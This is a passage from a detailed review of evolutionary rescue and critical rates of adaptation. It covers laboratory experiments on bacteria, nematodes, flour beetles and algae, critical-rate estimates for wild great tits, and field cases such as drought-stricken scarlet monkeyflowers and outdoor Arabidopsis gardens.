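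Sudden change closes this route because a cell would need both mutations at once. Suppose each of the two mutations arises once in 100 million cell divisions. A culture of many millions of cells has a fair chance of containing one or the other, but both would arise together in only one division in ten thousand trillion. If the dose rises slowly, the first mutation spreads while the dose is still low, and soon millions of cells carry it, any of which can acquire the second.

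In these bacteria, the speed of change determined which mutations could contribute to rescue, whereas the rescue formula treats the rate of rescue mutations as fixed. Using a rate measured under sudden exposure would therefore underestimate the chance of surviving the same dose if it built up slowly. According to the university's account, traces of antibiotics in farm and industrial waste water may be preparing bacteria to resist full doses.

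In Lindsey and colleagues' experiment, sudden change left fewer survivors than more gradual change, but those survivors had higher fitness. Later bacterial or viral lineages may not follow this pattern. Uecker and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Zhou and Zhang in which gradual change led to higher final fitness. Such comparisons include only the survivors, which are a more select group after sudden change. In algae short of phosphate, rapid change favoured a few mutations of large effect, while slower change led to adaptation through more mutations of smaller effect.

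### When slow change loses the best variants

A population that relies on genetic variants it already has may lose the ones it will need before conditions become extreme. Guzella, Dey and colleagues tested this in the nematode worm *C. elegans* (*Slower environmental change hinders adaptation from standing genetic variation*, 2018). Their worms could reproduce only by fertilising themselves, so their genes hardly mixed, and the experiment was too short for new mutations to contribute much. Selection could therefore do little more than change the proportions of the lineages present at the start, of which there were at least 212.

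Four worm populations were moved straight from a salt concentration of 25 millimolar to 305. Seven others reached 305 over 35 generations, in steps of 8 millimolar, and three control populations stayed at 25. In the populations exposed to the sudden change, a lineage called L28 had nearly replaced all the others by generation 50. In those exposed to the gradual change, a different lineage, L11, spread first, and L28 began to replace it once the populations had reached 305 millimolar.

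When Guzella and colleagues grew the two lineages separately, L11 did better below about 225 millimolar salt and L28 did better above it. The populations exposed to gradual change took 25 generations to reach that level, and L28 was at a disadvantage throughout. The slower the change, the longer L28 would have spent at low numbers, where chance could eliminate it.

To test whether this had happened, the researchers thawed frozen samples from generation 35 of all seven gradual populations and kept their descendants at full salt for 30 more generations. Each sample founded one population of 10,000 worms and three of 2,000.

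| Number of original populations | Where L28 spread among their descendants |
|---|---|
| 3 | Nowhere |
| 1 | Only in the large population |
| 2 | Only in some of the small populations |
| 1 | In all of them |

The third row is surprising because selection usually works better in large populations. Guzella and colleagues suggest that these samples also contained other lineages that did almost as well as L28 in high salt, and that these held L28 back in the large populations but were lost by chance in some of the small ones.

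Freezing and thawing may have eliminated the last L28 worms from some samples, so the experiment does not show how often gradual change alone would have eliminated them. Because the researchers kept population sizes constant, they measured how well the worms adapted, not whether they survived. Nothing in the results suggests that populations without L28 would have died out.

The bacteria had to build up resistance through successive mutations, which takes time. The worm populations already contained the best available lineage, but it was at a disadvantage in milder conditions. Small populations of animals and plants mostly depend on existing variation, as the worms did, so the microbe experiments may exaggerate how much slow change helps them. But most animals reproduce sexually, which can reassemble a good combination of genes after the lineage carrying it has been lost. Guzella and colleagues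 leave open which effect would be larger.

### Flour beetles: numbers, diversity and past crashes

Red flour beetles, which reproduce sexually and have a laboratory generation time of about five weeks, are a closer stand-in for endangered animals. Experimenters typically move them from wheat flour to corn flour, on which they reproduce poorly. In experiments by Agashe and colleagues, beetles from a single strain declined on corn and eventually died out, but mixtures of strains often recovered. More diverse mixtures recovered more often and reached higher numbers.

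Ruth Hufbauer, Brett Melbourne and colleagues compared demographic, genetic and evolutionary rescue in a 2015 experiment on small beetle populations. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Rescuing species from extinction* (2015), the arrival of a few genetically distinct beetles made extinction less likely and greatly increased fitness and population size. Colorado State University's *Using beetles to learn how to save endangered species* reports that one to three were enough, and that both the smaller and the larger populations were growing rapidly two generations later. Adding genetically similar beetles also helped the larger populations somewhat. Hufbauer thinks the new genes both reduced inbreeding and helped the beetles adapt to the new food, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery was due to adaptation.

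A population that has recovered from a past crash may still lack genetic variation. Olazcuaga, Lincke and colleagues (2023), in *Population demographic history and evolutionary rescue*, tested how this affects its chances of surviving in a new environment. They reduced some populations to two beetles, then let them grow to six for the next generation (an intermediate bottleneck) or held them at two again (a strong bottleneck). After six more generations on good food, they moved these populations, and others from a large, diverse stock, to flour that was 97% corn, starting each population with 100 beetles.

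| | No bottleneck | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations | 23 | 23 | 34 |
| Expected genetic diversity at the start (source population = 1) | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Extinct within six generations | 0 | 5 (22%) | 8 (24%) |
| Lowest average size of surviving populations | 96 | 65 | 60 |
| Offspring per adult at the end | 2.57 | 1.70 | 1.87 |

All the populations were the same size when they started on corn, so a census then would not have shown which were vulnerable. The two kinds of bottleneck had similar effects, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. It also can't show whether populations went extinct because the crashes removed variants that would have helped the beetles adapt to corn, or because inbreeding made the beetles less healthy on any food.

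Another problem with calling the survivors rescued is that some of them might have lived through six generations on corn without adapting. The diverse populations hardly fell below their starting size on average, and the experiment had no populations that were prevented from evolving.

Stewart, Morris and colleagues (2017), in *The power of evolutionary rescue is constrained by genetic load*, did include such a control. They founded populations of 10 or 40 beetles on two corn diets, one much poorer than the other. In the control populations they counted the beetles each generation and then replaced every one with a beetle from a large stock that lived on wheat. Numbers could rise and fall as usual, but the beetles could not pass on any adaptation to corn. (A mother's diet affects her young, so the replacements first spent a generation on the corn diet.)

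The evolving populations died out less often than the controls, and for the first four or five generations they were also larger. By the eighth generation, most had declined to about the level of the controls. When the researchers mixed beetles from different evolving populations, performance recovered. This suggests that different harmful variants had become common by chance in each small population, and that mixing masked them again.

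If Stewart and colleagues had stopped after five generations, they would have reported that evolution helped the populations. Many reports of rescue, at least in animals, are based on periods about that short. The control populations also avoided inbreeding because their beetles came from a large stock. The comparison therefore measures the benefits of adaptation minus the harm done by inbreeding and chance, which is the net effect that matters for a small wild population.

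In a 2024 experiment on flour beetles, cited by Uecker and colleagues, competition within the population made rescue less likely. This result agrees with the simulations by Nordstrom and colleagues and supports their side of the theoretical dispute about crowding.

### Sex and mutation rates

The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* can reproduce with or without sex, so researchers can compare the two in one species. Lachapelle and Bell exposed it to increasing salt, and the few populations that survived the highest concentration all came from the one treatment that combined several clones with sexual reproduction. In 2023 Petkovic and Colegrave also varied how fast the salt increased. Populations that always reproduced sexually did best at intermediate speeds, and those that could reproduce either way did best at the highest speed. Purely asexual populations never did better than sexual ones.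 The experiment only partly supports the theoretical prediction that more asexual reproduction helps after a sudden change.

A higher mutation rate can also determine whether a population survives. Two *mutator* strains of *E. coli*, which have unusually high mutation rates, could survive doses of the antibiotic cefotaxime that always killed ordinary *E. coli*. Gifford and colleagues (2023) mixed mutators into *E. coli* populations in different proportions and exposed the populations to one antibiotic or two. Mutators made resistance to both drugs more likely to emerge, even in populations exposed to only one of them.

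Gifford and colleagues then built a model of their experiment with carefully estimated parameters, and its predictions closely matched the observed outcomes in number as well as in direction. The model included only mutations in the genes that each drug targets. Some bacteria had evolved changes in the pumps that expel many drugs from the cell, and some had evolved further changes in their mutation rate, but these changes were not needed to explain the results. Uecker and colleagues regard such quantitative comparisons as rare. Most experiments have tested only whether a factor raises or lowers the chance of rescue.

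### Limits of the experiments

The chance of rescue is the proportion of populations that are rescued, so estimating it takes many replicates under the same conditions, which are rarely available outside a laboratory. Survival alone doesn't prove that a population evolved. Bell describes lines of *Chlamydomonas* that had evolved in salt and could tolerate up to 20 grams per litre when moved there directly, which their ancestors could not. But the ancestors also survived at 20 grams per litre if they had first spent time at a lower concentration. Crosses with the ancestor showed that part of the evolved lines' tolerance was inherited. Gradual treatments give individuals time to adjust as well as giving populations time to evolve, so without crosses or sequencing, researchers can't rule out that some of the benefit of slow change comes from plasticity.

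The level of stress that a laboratory population of microbes can survive also depends partly on how much researchers dilute it. They usually maintain cultures by repeatedly moving a small sample of each into fresh medium, and often the stress makes a population decline only in combination with this dilution. If they transfer 1% each time, a population has to multiply 100-fold between transfers to maintain its numbers. One that multiplies only 64-fold (six doublings) shrinks by 36% per cycle and is down to about 1% of its original size after ten cycles, although its cells keep dividing. If the researchers transferred 2% instead, the same population would grow.

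Dilution also discards rare mutants. With a 1% transfer, a mutant that has reached 50 copies still has a 60% chance of being lost. The model by Gifford and colleagues includes these losses, but most models of rescue do not.

Models and experiments also differ in the variation present at the start. Models usually assume that harmful variants have already reached a balance between mutation and selection, whereas a culture grown from a single cell starts with none. A variant that reduces fitness by 1% takes about 100 generations to reach nearly two thirds of its frequency at that balance. Some rescue variants did not measurably reduce fitness before the stress, and these could be more common than the models assume. Such cases bear on how often previously neutral variants rescue populations, a question Orr and Unckless left open.

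Bell warns that results from large populations of small organisms may not apply to small populations of large ones. Olazcuaga and Hufbauer (2024), in *Evolution fails to rescue a population in an increasingly variable environment*, note that theory and experiments make rescue look common, yet there are few likely examples from nature, all of them under strong, consistent selection. Selection in the wild generally varies over time and between places, unlike the selection that experimenters have studied so far. A long-lived animal may face several conditions in its lifetime.

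Evidence about the critical rate, the fastest change that a population could sustain indefinitely, is indirect. Experiments typically compare a few speeds of change and stop at a fixed level of stress. They show that slower change is usually safer, but they do not measure the critical rate.

The standard models predict that a population is more likely to survive if it can grow faster once it has adapted to the new environment. Uecker and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested this prediction. A researcher could vary the quality of the medium, but a richer medium might also slow the decline of the original type, leaving more time for rescue mutations to arise. The experiment would have to separate that effect from the effect of faster growth.

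## Estimates of critical rates in wild populations

Field biologists calculate a wild population's critical rate from measurements of the quantities in the formula by Chevin and colleagues, such as genetic variance, strength of selection and plasticity. They cannot measure the rate directly, because that would require speeding up climate change around the population until it died out. The calculation requires decades of records, which few populations have. Such records exist for great tits in England and the Netherlands, but the calculated rates differ greatly between the two countries.

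### From nest boxes to a critical rate

Wytham Woods has 1,020 nest boxes, and great tits occupy about 217 of them in an average year. Fieldworkers note the date of the first egg in each nest, ring the nestlings and catch the parents there, so they know which young birds survive to breed in the wood. Vedder and colleagues used the records from 1960 to 2010.

The estimate of selection comes from 8,646 laying dates, sorted into ten groups by how early or late each was for its year. A bell-shaped curve fitted to each group's average number of young per nest that later returned to breed had a width of 11.6 days. Laying dates within a single year had a standard deviation of 5.4 days, so the strength of selection was 1/(11.6² + 5.4²), or 0.0061.

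Vedder and colleagues estimated plasticity from 1,874 females that bred more than once, comparing each female's laying dates in warmer and colder springs. They estimated the optimum from winter moth caterpillars, which drop from the oaks to pupate in the ground. The date by which half have dropped, known for each of 43 years, indicates when food is most plentiful. They preferred this to estimating the optimum from the birds' own breeding success, because the healthiest females may both lay early and raise more young, regardless of when caterpillars are most plentiful.

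Combined with earlier estimates of the other quantities, these values give the critical rates already mentioned, 0.47 °C a year with plasticity and 0.028 °C without it. Projected spring warming in the area is 0.021, 0.025 and 0.030 °C a year under low, medium and high emissions. The critical rate with plasticity is far above all three projections, but only the high-emissions projection exceeds the critical rate without it.

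Most of the uncertainty in the lower figure comes from the genetic variance, whose standard error is a quarter of the estimate. This alone gives a range of about 0.014 to 0.043 °C a year for the critical rate. Vedder and colleagues estimated a 60% chance that warming under high emissions would exceed the critical rate without plasticity. A rough calculation from their standard errors gives a chance of one in three under medium emissions and one in six under low emissions.

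The choice of source for the genetic variance can affect the critical rate more than the standard error does. Murray and colleagues use a published genetic variance for great tits of 5.96, against 2.62 in the Wytham calculation. The larger value would raise the critical rate without plasticity from 0.028 to 0.065 °C a year, or from 0.014 to 0.032 after their correction for the fact that only females lay. Vedder and colleagues suspect that many published variances are too high. Related birds often breed in similar surroundings, so they may lay at similar times for non-genetic reasons.

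### A gloomier answer from the Netherlands

In *Predicting demographically sustainable rates of adaptation*, Gienapp, Lof and colleagues (2013) calculated the best laying date instead of inferring it from caterpillar data. They used stochastic dynamic programming, a method for finding the best decision at each point in time when later conditions are uncertain, and predicted how the best date would move under three climate scenarios. They then used these predictions in two closely related models of the critical rate.

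In both models, even mild warming was close to the critical rate, and warming near the upper end of international projections clearly exceeded it. Gienapp and colleagues tentatively concluded that evolution and plasticity together would save the population only if warming stayed mild, and warned that many of the models' simplifying assumptions were untested.

Vedder and colleagues attribute most of the difference from their own result to three inputs: the Dutch birds respond less to spring warmth, selection on them is weaker, and the Dutch scenarios include warming of up to 0.067 °C a year. Imperfect plasticity is much more dangerous when warming is faster. With Wytham's values for everything else, a shortfall in plasticity of 2.2 days per degree would be enough to put a population past its limit at 0.067 °C a year, while at 0.030 °C a year it would take a shortfall of five days per degree.

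### What the males contribute

Murray and colleagues added the males' influence on laying dates to the formula with a quantity ψ (psi), the number of days by which a female shifts her laying for each day's shift in the male's behaviour. If the male and female traits are genetically independent, the critical rate is inversely proportional to

|Bf − ψ × Bm|

where Bf is the distance that the best laying date moves per degree of warming, and Bm is the same for the best timing of the male's behaviour. From published studies they derived a ψ of −0.93 for common gulls, 0.64 for great tits and 1.8 for song sparrows.

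The table gives the rates, in °C a year, calculated with their formula for the three species. The calculation assumes equally strong selection on each (0.005), a best laying date that moves five days per degree, and no plastic response to temperature.

| Species | Males ignored | Males' optimum moves as fast as females' | Males' optimum moves twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common gull | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
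| Great tit | 0.031 | 0.086 | 0.111 |
| Song sparrow | 0.108 | 0.135 | 0.042 |

Female gulls lay later when males evolve to start earlier, so the males hold the population back. Song sparrows benefit from the males' influence until the males' optimum moves too fast, at which point females lay too early. Murray and colleagues treated the speed of the males' optimum as unknown and explored a range of values, so for song sparrows even the direction of the effect is uncertain. (The growth rate they used for song sparrows comes from a different species, the rock sparrow.)

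### Mosquitoes and coral reefs

Mosquitoes seem better placed than birds to keep up with warming. In *How will mosquitoes adapt to climate warming?*, Couper, Farner and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence for each quantity in the same formula. Even by high estimates, mosquitoes live about three months, and several disease-carrying species have growth rates of 0.19 to 0.38 per generation. But the researchers found no study of how much heat tolerance varies within a mosquito population. Comparisons between populations conflict. In some species, mosquitoes from hotter places tolerate more heat, while other studies found the opposite or hardly any difference. It is also poorly known how plastic mosquitoes are and how the optimum moves.

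These gaps matter more than the uncertainty about growth. The twofold range in the growth rates changes the critical rate by a factor of only 1.4. A twofold error in the genetic variance would double or halve the critical rate, and an error in plasticity can matter even more. Couper and colleagues could therefore conclude that short generations and fast growth favour adaptation, but could not give a precise critical rate.

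Some forecasts predict that mosquito-borne disease will decline where the climate becomes too hot for mosquitoes. Couper and colleagues point out that these forecasts mostly treat heat tolerance as fixed and will underestimate future disease if mosquitoes evolve to tolerate more heat.

Uecker and colleagues report a modelling prediction that corals would be more likely to adapt if planners considered evolution when setting up marine protected areas. Comparing such plans can require less precision than estimating a critical rate, because an error in the genetic variance that affects two candidate sites equally may leave their ranking unchanged.

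### Change without a known optimum

Records of trait change exist for many more populations than estimates of critical rates do. Even a steady change in the expected direction does not show that a population evolved or that it kept up with environmental change.

Corsican blue tits now lay significantly earlier than they did 40 years ago. Biquet (2022), in *Phenotypic plasticity drives phenological changes*, attributes this to plasticity, although laying date is heritable and under directional selection. Martin, da Silva and colleagues (2023), in *When will a changing climate outpace adaptive evolution?*, explain that plasticity can hide genetic differences from selection until it reaches its limits. A population may then face extreme conditions abruptly, having evolved little.

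Whether a population has kept up with a moving optimum depends on where the optimum is, which biologists seldom know. Simulations by Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, show that a record of the trait alone is weak evidence that a population has kept up. Among populations that lasted at least 10,000 generations, the optimum moved by a median of 0.0319 standard deviations per generation and the average trait value by 0.0312. A shortfall of that size adds up to only 0.02 standard deviations over 30 generations, too little for a field study to detect, but to seven standard deviations over 10,000 generations.

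Continuing selection is a better sign of a lag. Murray and colleagues cite meta-analyses which found that birds breed earlier than they used to and that selection still favours earlier breeding. Radchuk, Reed and colleagues (2019) state their conclusion in the title of their meta-analysis, *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient*. But selection for early laying does not prove that the birds lag behind the optimum. If healthy females lay early and also raise more young, early laying will appear advantageous even in a well-adapted population.

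Biologists can test adaptation more directly by moving organisms between sites. If newcomers from a warmer site outperform the locals, the locals probably lag behind their optimum. Martin and colleagues note that few kinds of organism can be moved this way, and that the cooler conditions needed for comparison may no longer exist.

### A general limit, and the warning about long generations

Pagel and colleagues wanted a benchmark for species less closely studied than great tits. They simulated about 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, drawing most characteristics, such as heritability, from surveys of natural populations. After 10,000 generations in a constant environment, the optimum began to move, at a different speed for each population. The median population lasted 141 generations. If a population counts as doomed once half its members die in a single generation, the median drops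 to 47 generations.

Only 5% of the populations survived all 240,000 generations. The survivors' traits changed by a median of 3.1% of a standard deviation per generation. These populations gained about twice as much new variation from mutation as the others, and correcting for this lowered the median rate to 1.9%. From these results and from theory, Pagel and colleagues concluded that most species can sustain rates of 2–4% or less, well below the 10% that biologists often quote from Bürger and Lynch.

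The range is typical, but many populations would have a higher or lower limit. A quarter of the surviving populations kept up with an optimum that moved by at least 6.6% per generation, and another quarter faced one that moved by no more than 1.2%.

Pagel and colleagues compared the limit with real change, using Radchuk and colleagues' data on the timing of breeding and migration in 37 populations, nearly all of them birds. In the 25 populations whose timing had advanced, the median change was 2.2% of a standard deviation a year. The fastest, a population of scops owls, changed by 11% a year, but its record covered only seven years. Change was slower in longer records, and the trend suggested a long-term rate of about 1% a year.

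In a species with a generation time of four years, a change of 1% a year amounts to 4% per generation, the top of the sustainable range. Pagel and colleagues therefore consider species with longer generations especially endangered, and suspect that some with generations of two to four years are already falling behind. For the polar bear, which has a generation time of 11 years, the same yearly change would be 11% per generation.

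This comparison treats all the observed change as genetic, although plasticity may account for much of it. Under high emissions, for example, the Wytham birds' optimum would move by about 5% of a standard deviation per generation, which is above the proposed limit. Because of plasticity, evolution would have to supply only about 0.3%.

Pagel and colleagues left plasticity out because biologists seldom know how closely plasticity matches the movement of the optimum. They are also wary of the very high critical rates including it produces. At 0.47 °C a year, springs at Wytham would be more than 9 °C warmer within 20 years, and nobody has measured how the birds respond to such temperatures.

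Some of their concern remains even with moderate plasticity. Vedder and colleagues cite British data in which predators of plant-eating animals advanced their timing only about half as fast as plants and plant-eaters did. Suppose a bird has the great tit's genetic variance and strength of selection, half the plasticity it needs, a generation time of four years and the growth rate typical of such a bird. Its critical rate would be 0.028 °C a year, slightly below the warming rate projected for Wytham under high emissions. Murray and colleagues' correction would halve that critical rate.

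Records over millions of years give far lower rates. Martin and colleagues cite an estimate that the upper heat limits of cold-blooded animals evolved by about 0.8 °C per million years, while the climate could warm by several degrees in a century. But such averages include long periods when the climate was stable and selection did not favor a change in heat tolerance, so they almost certainly underestimate how fast species can evolve when it does.

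### Measuring variance in fitness instead

All the critical rates above depend on choosing a trait, finding its optimum and measuring how fitness declines with distance from that optimum. Some researchers avoid these steps by measuring the additive genetic variance in fitness directly, using pedigrees and counts of each individual's offspring. When fitness is expressed relative to the population's average, this variance equals the proportion by which selection raises mean fitness in one generation. As in Holt's simplified model, a variance of 0.05 would offset an environment that lowered fitness by 5% per generation.

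In 2022 Bonnet and colleagues reported substantial genetic variance in fitness across 19 wild populations of birds and mammals. If these populations are representative, birds and mammals in general are adapting to environmental change through selection, according to *Low interspecific variation and no phylogenetic signal in additive genetic variance*.

Studies of single populations are less consistent. McFarlane, Gorrell and colleagues (2014), in *Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness*, found hardly any such variance in North American red squirrels. Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis (2022), in *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird*, studied common terns using 28 years of records on about 6,000 birds. They estimated that additive genetic variance was practically zero both for whether a bird left any offspring and for how many it left, but the uncertainty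 was large. Simulations suggested that they could have detected a variance of 0.05 in the first measure, but they lacked the data to test the second reliably. The terns may therefore have useful genetic variation that the study did not detect.

A study of wild female baboons in Kenya, *Lifetime fitness and annual survival are heritable and highly genetically correlated*, estimated a heritability of 0.25 for lifetime breeding success. All the genetic variance came from differences in whether females survived to reproduce successfully for the first time. The estimates predicted faster evolution than the researchers observed. A worsening environment may have masked genetic improvement, or social effects may have inflated the estimated genetic variance.

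Estimating a critical rate requires measuring how much the environment lowers mean fitness each generation, as well as the additive genetic variance in fitness. *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* notes that it remains unclear how fast mean fitness changes in natural populations. The variance also reflects selection from all causes, including disease and competition for mates, so a large value does not show that a population is adapting to warming in particular.

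### How close wild populations are to their limits

The most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates differ mainly in how they treat plasticity. Vedder and colleagues see little risk to the Wytham tits because plasticity accounts for most of the birds' response, and they expect it to continue beyond the temperatures observed so far. Pagel and colleagues compare observed change with a purely genetic limit and find many long-lived species in danger. Bonnet and colleagues' results are more encouraging about evolution itself, but they do not show whether the populations face change above or below a critical rate.

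Researchers also disagree about whether a lag reduces numbers at all, although the formula assumes that it does. At Wytham, the match between breeding and the food peak explains about 13% of annual population growth, but Vedder and colleagues report that it hardly affects growth in the Dutch population, for which Gienapp and colleagues calculated the greater danger. In *Early birds of the future*, a 2023 account from NIOO-KNAW, the Dutch institute that studies these birds, Visser argues that warming is too fast for them and that reduced competition hides the effect on their numbers. In an experiment by the institute, birds with genes for early laying and birds with genes for late laying did not differ in fitness in the wild, which suggests that selection on laying date was weak when the researchers measured it.

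If competition is hiding the damage, stable numbers are only weak evidence that a population is safe. In *Phenological asynchrony*, Simmonds, Cole and colleagues modelled great tits together with their caterpillar prey and found that plasticity at first kept the two synchronised as the climate changed. Beyond a certain degree of mistiming, the tit population in the model quickly went extinct. This result is compatible with the reassuring Wytham calculation, because the birds may be far from their limit now and still decline abruptly if their plastic response stops keeping pace.

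## Evolutionary rescue observed outside the laboratory

Critical rates are forecasts, but biologists can also look back at wild populations that crashed and then recovered, and ask whether evolution saved them. *Evolutionary rescue during extreme drought*, a 2024 preprint by Anstett, Anstett and colleagues about a Californian wildflower, lists three things such a study must show: that environmental change caused the population to decline, that the population evolved during the decline, and that this evolution caused the recovery. Field biologists can measure a decline and a genetic change, but to show the third, they also need to know what would have happened to the same population if it had not evolved.

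### The missing comparison

In the earlier example of 100 populations, 90 survive with evolution and 60 without it. Uecker and colleagues compare this with a harsher case, in which 40 survive with evolution and 10 without it. The last two rows of the table are based on the assumption that evolution never destroys a population that would have survived without it.

| | Milder case | Harsher case |
|---|---|---|
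| Survive with evolution | 90 | 40 |
| Survive without evolution | 60 | 10 |
| Extra survival | 30 points | 30 points |
| Share of doomed populations that evolution saves | 75% | 33% |
| Share of survivors that owe their survival to evolution | 33% | 75% |

In the milder case, two out of three surviving populations would have persisted without evolving, even if all of them did evolve. A biologist who finds that a surviving population has adapted therefore can't conclude that adaptation saved it.

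"Without evolution" can also mean several things. A modeller can switch off mutation, give every individual the same average trait, or make offspring's traits independent of their parents', and these choices can give different answers. Giving every individual the average trait also removes the standing load, so the comparison population does better than a real one that had only stopped evolving. Stewart and colleagues replaced their flour beetles with unadapted stock every generation, but nobody can do this with a wild population.

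Finally, evolution can delay a population's extinction without preventing it. In one of Uecker and colleagues' examples, the original type declines at a rate of 0.08 per unit of time, halving in number about every 9 units, while a fitter mutant declines at 0.01, halving about every 69. Researchers who surveyed the population only briefly could easily mistake the slower decline for a rescue.

### Scarlet monkeyflowers in the Californian drought

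The scarlet monkeyflower (*Mimulus cardinalis*) is a perennial herb that grows beside streams from northern Baja California to southern Oregon. From 2012 to 2015, California had its most extreme four-year drought in more than 10,000 years. Anstett and colleagues had been surveying the plants since 2010 and had stored seeds and leaves from before the drought, so they could track changes in both population size and genetics throughout the drought. They published the study in *Science* in March 2026, and the detailed figures are in the 2024 preprint.

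Each year until 2018, the researchers recorded survival, growth, reproduction and new seedlings in 19 populations, and used these records to calculate how fast each population was growing or shrinking. Populations did worst where winter rainfall fell furthest below normal, which suggests that the drought caused the declines. According to Prisco's CNN report *A wildflower in California reveals a newly documented evolutionary process*, some populations shrank by up to 90% from their peak, although the species as a whole was not in danger.

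To find genetic variants that might matter in a drought, the researchers sequenced 347 plants from 55 populations sampled between 2007 and 2011. Using nine measures of temperature, rainfall and moisture, they found 605 variants whose frequency varied with the local climate. For 374 of these, the relationship was clear enough to identify the version typical of hot, dry places. They then tracked those versions in 11 populations between 2010 and 2016, using the genomes of another 401 plants.

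To account for genetic drift, Anstett and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of variants with no link to climate and measured how much those had changed.

| What the researchers measured | Populations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth during the drought | 19 | 15 declined |
| Change in drought-associated variants | 11 | 3 shifted towards them by more than chance would explain |
| Growth after the drought | 19 | 14 grew; 3 remained locally extinct |
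| Evolution and later growth together | 10 | The more a population had shifted towards the variants, the faster it grew |

The last row is the main evidence for rescue. Differences in evolution accounted for about half the differences in later growth. Genetic diversity across the whole genome did not predict recovery. Diversity in the climate-associated variants predicted it weakly, and the relationship became strong only after the researchers excluded three populations with exceptionally many seedlings.

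There is also some evidence about what the genetic changes did. The University of British Columbia's *Wild plants can rapidly evolve to rescue themselves from climate change* reports that descendants in the fastest-evolving populations lost less water from their leaves while taking in carbon. Daniel Anstett told CNN that the plants now developed more slowly and lived longer, instead of setting seed quickly before the water ran out.

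### Did evolution cause the recovery?

Ten populations are very few for estimating a correlation. The preprint's figures imply a correlation of about 0.7, with a 95% range from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. Evolution towards the drought-associated variants was also concentrated in the south. Three of the four southernmost populations moved in that direction, while four of the seven further north moved away from it. Anything else that helped southern populations after the drought would have produced a similar pattern.

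Anstett and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that reduced crowding let the worst-hit populations recover fastest. They found no relationship between populations' growth rates before and after the drought, which counts against this explanation.

The other possible explanation for the recovery was that the rain came back. If that alone had restored the populations, those with the wettest and coolest weather after the drought should have grown fastest, and they did not. But this test only compares populations with each other. If the end of the drought increased growth in all of them, evolution might explain why some recovered faster than others without having saved any. Of the ten populations with both demographic and genetic data, at least two recovered even though any shift towards drought-associated variants was small enough to be due to chance.

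The monkeyflower case also differs from Gomulkiewicz and Holt's model because the rain returned. In the model, the environment stays bad and a population that doesn't evolve is certain to die out. When conditions improve, some populations survive without evolving, as in the example with 60 survivors out of 100. Nobody knows how many of the monkeyflower populations would have survived without evolving.

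*Rapid evolution predicts demographic recovery after extreme drought* (Anstett, Anstett and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful claim than its preprint. The preprint's abstract said that the findings demonstrate evolutionary rescue in the wild, while the published paper says that they demonstrate "the possibility of evolutionary rescue in the wild". The new title fits the evidence, since rapid evolution did predict recovery. The university stated that plants needed the climate-related variants to recover, but a correlation cannot show this.

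For a stronger test, researchers could sow stored seeds from before and after the drought side by side at a dry site and count the surviving offspring. If the older stock failed to replace itself and the newer stock succeeded, the case for rescue would be much stronger. As a complementary approach, Uecker and colleagues suggest using a model tailored to the species to simulate the drought without evolution.

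Even a real rescue might not last. Selection may have used up genetic variation that the plants will need to adapt to other stresses, and the southern populations may be close to their physiological limits.

### Thirty outdoor gardens

Replicate populations would make the comparison easier, and *Rapid adaptation and extinction in synchronized outdoor evolution experiments of Arabidopsis* (Wu, Bellagio and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that provided them under natural weather. The researchers mixed seeds from 231 lines of thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small annual plant, collected across its native range. Collaborators sowed the same mixture in 12 trays at each of 43 sites in Europe, the Middle East and the United States, and left the plants without water, fertiliser or shelter for up to five years. Seven sites failed for practical reasons. At six others all the plants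 died within months, possibly because of the climate, which left 30 sites with usable data.

The populations evolved quickly. Genetic changes were about three times as large as predicted by the simplest model of random drift, and about 1.4 times as large as predicted by a model that allows for self-fertilisation, this species' usual way of reproducing. In 24 of the 30 gardens, separate trays changed in similar ways, which drift would not cause. Lines from warm places tended to spread in warm gardens and lines from cold places in cold ones.

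Wu and colleagues also found the kind of lag that is hard to measure in birds. Among lines with a narrow temperature range, which came mostly from the warmer parts of the species' range, plants did best in gardens 1.5 to 2 °C colder than their place of origin. The climate has warmed by about that much, so these lines seem better suited to the past climate than to the present one.

In eight of the 30 gardens, numbers had recovered by the third generation, in some of them along a U-shaped curve. Wu and colleagues interpret this as evolutionary rescue in some climates. They may be right, but all 12 trays in a garden share the same weather, so one good spring could raise numbers in all of them. The experiment lacked controls that could not evolve, such as a few trays resown each year with the original mixture, which would have shown how much of the recovery was due to the weather. The populations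 also started with far more genetic variation than ordinary wild populations, which would make rescue more likely.

Other populations died out, particularly in the warmest gardens. To see how these differed from the survivors, Wu and colleagues built a model that predicted each garden's genetic changes from those in the other gardens. At sites with an average annual temperature of about 15 °C, a population had a more than 50% chance of surviving only if the model's prediction explained more than 15% of its genetic change in the first year.

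The researchers suggest that extreme conditions killed so many plants that selection could no longer work effectively, and they compare this with the evolutionary tipping points described in theory. A simpler possibility is that erratic change is a symptom of a population that is already failing, because chance has a large effect on which genes the plants carry when only a handful survive. Erratic change could be a useful warning sign under either explanation.

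### Polluted killifish and Tasmanian devils

Killifish are small fish that live in coastal marshes and estuaries, some in water so contaminated with industrial chemicals that it would kill fish from cleaner sites. In 2019 Elias Oziolor and colleagues studied Gulf killifish around Galveston Bay in Texas. They concluded that some of the fish's resistance came from a genetic variant acquired by interbreeding with Atlantic killifish, a related species. If so, genes from outside the population helped it adapt, much as they do in genetic rescue.

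The pollution is an obvious threat to the fish and the variant is an obvious remedy, but there is no record of the fish declining and recovering while the variant spread. The researchers had to infer that history from the genomes of living fish. A population crash removes variation across the whole genome, while a variant that spreads rapidly carries neighbouring DNA with it and leaves a stretch that is nearly identical in every individual. Theorists predict that when both happen together, the pattern often differs only slightly from that of a variant spreading in a population of constant size, and even a clear pattern would not prove that the variant ended the crash.

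Biologists have tracked the numbers of Tasmanian devils much more closely. The devils have declined severely because of a contagious facial cancer spread by biting. Genetic studies found rapid changes in the surviving populations, including in regions of the genome that may affect resistance. But it is not clear that the devils would have died out without these changes. A parasite that kills most of its hosts has fewer left to infect, so it spreads less easily, and the hosts may recover without evolving. Early models of the disease predicted extinction, but later ones predicted that the devils would survive even without evolving.

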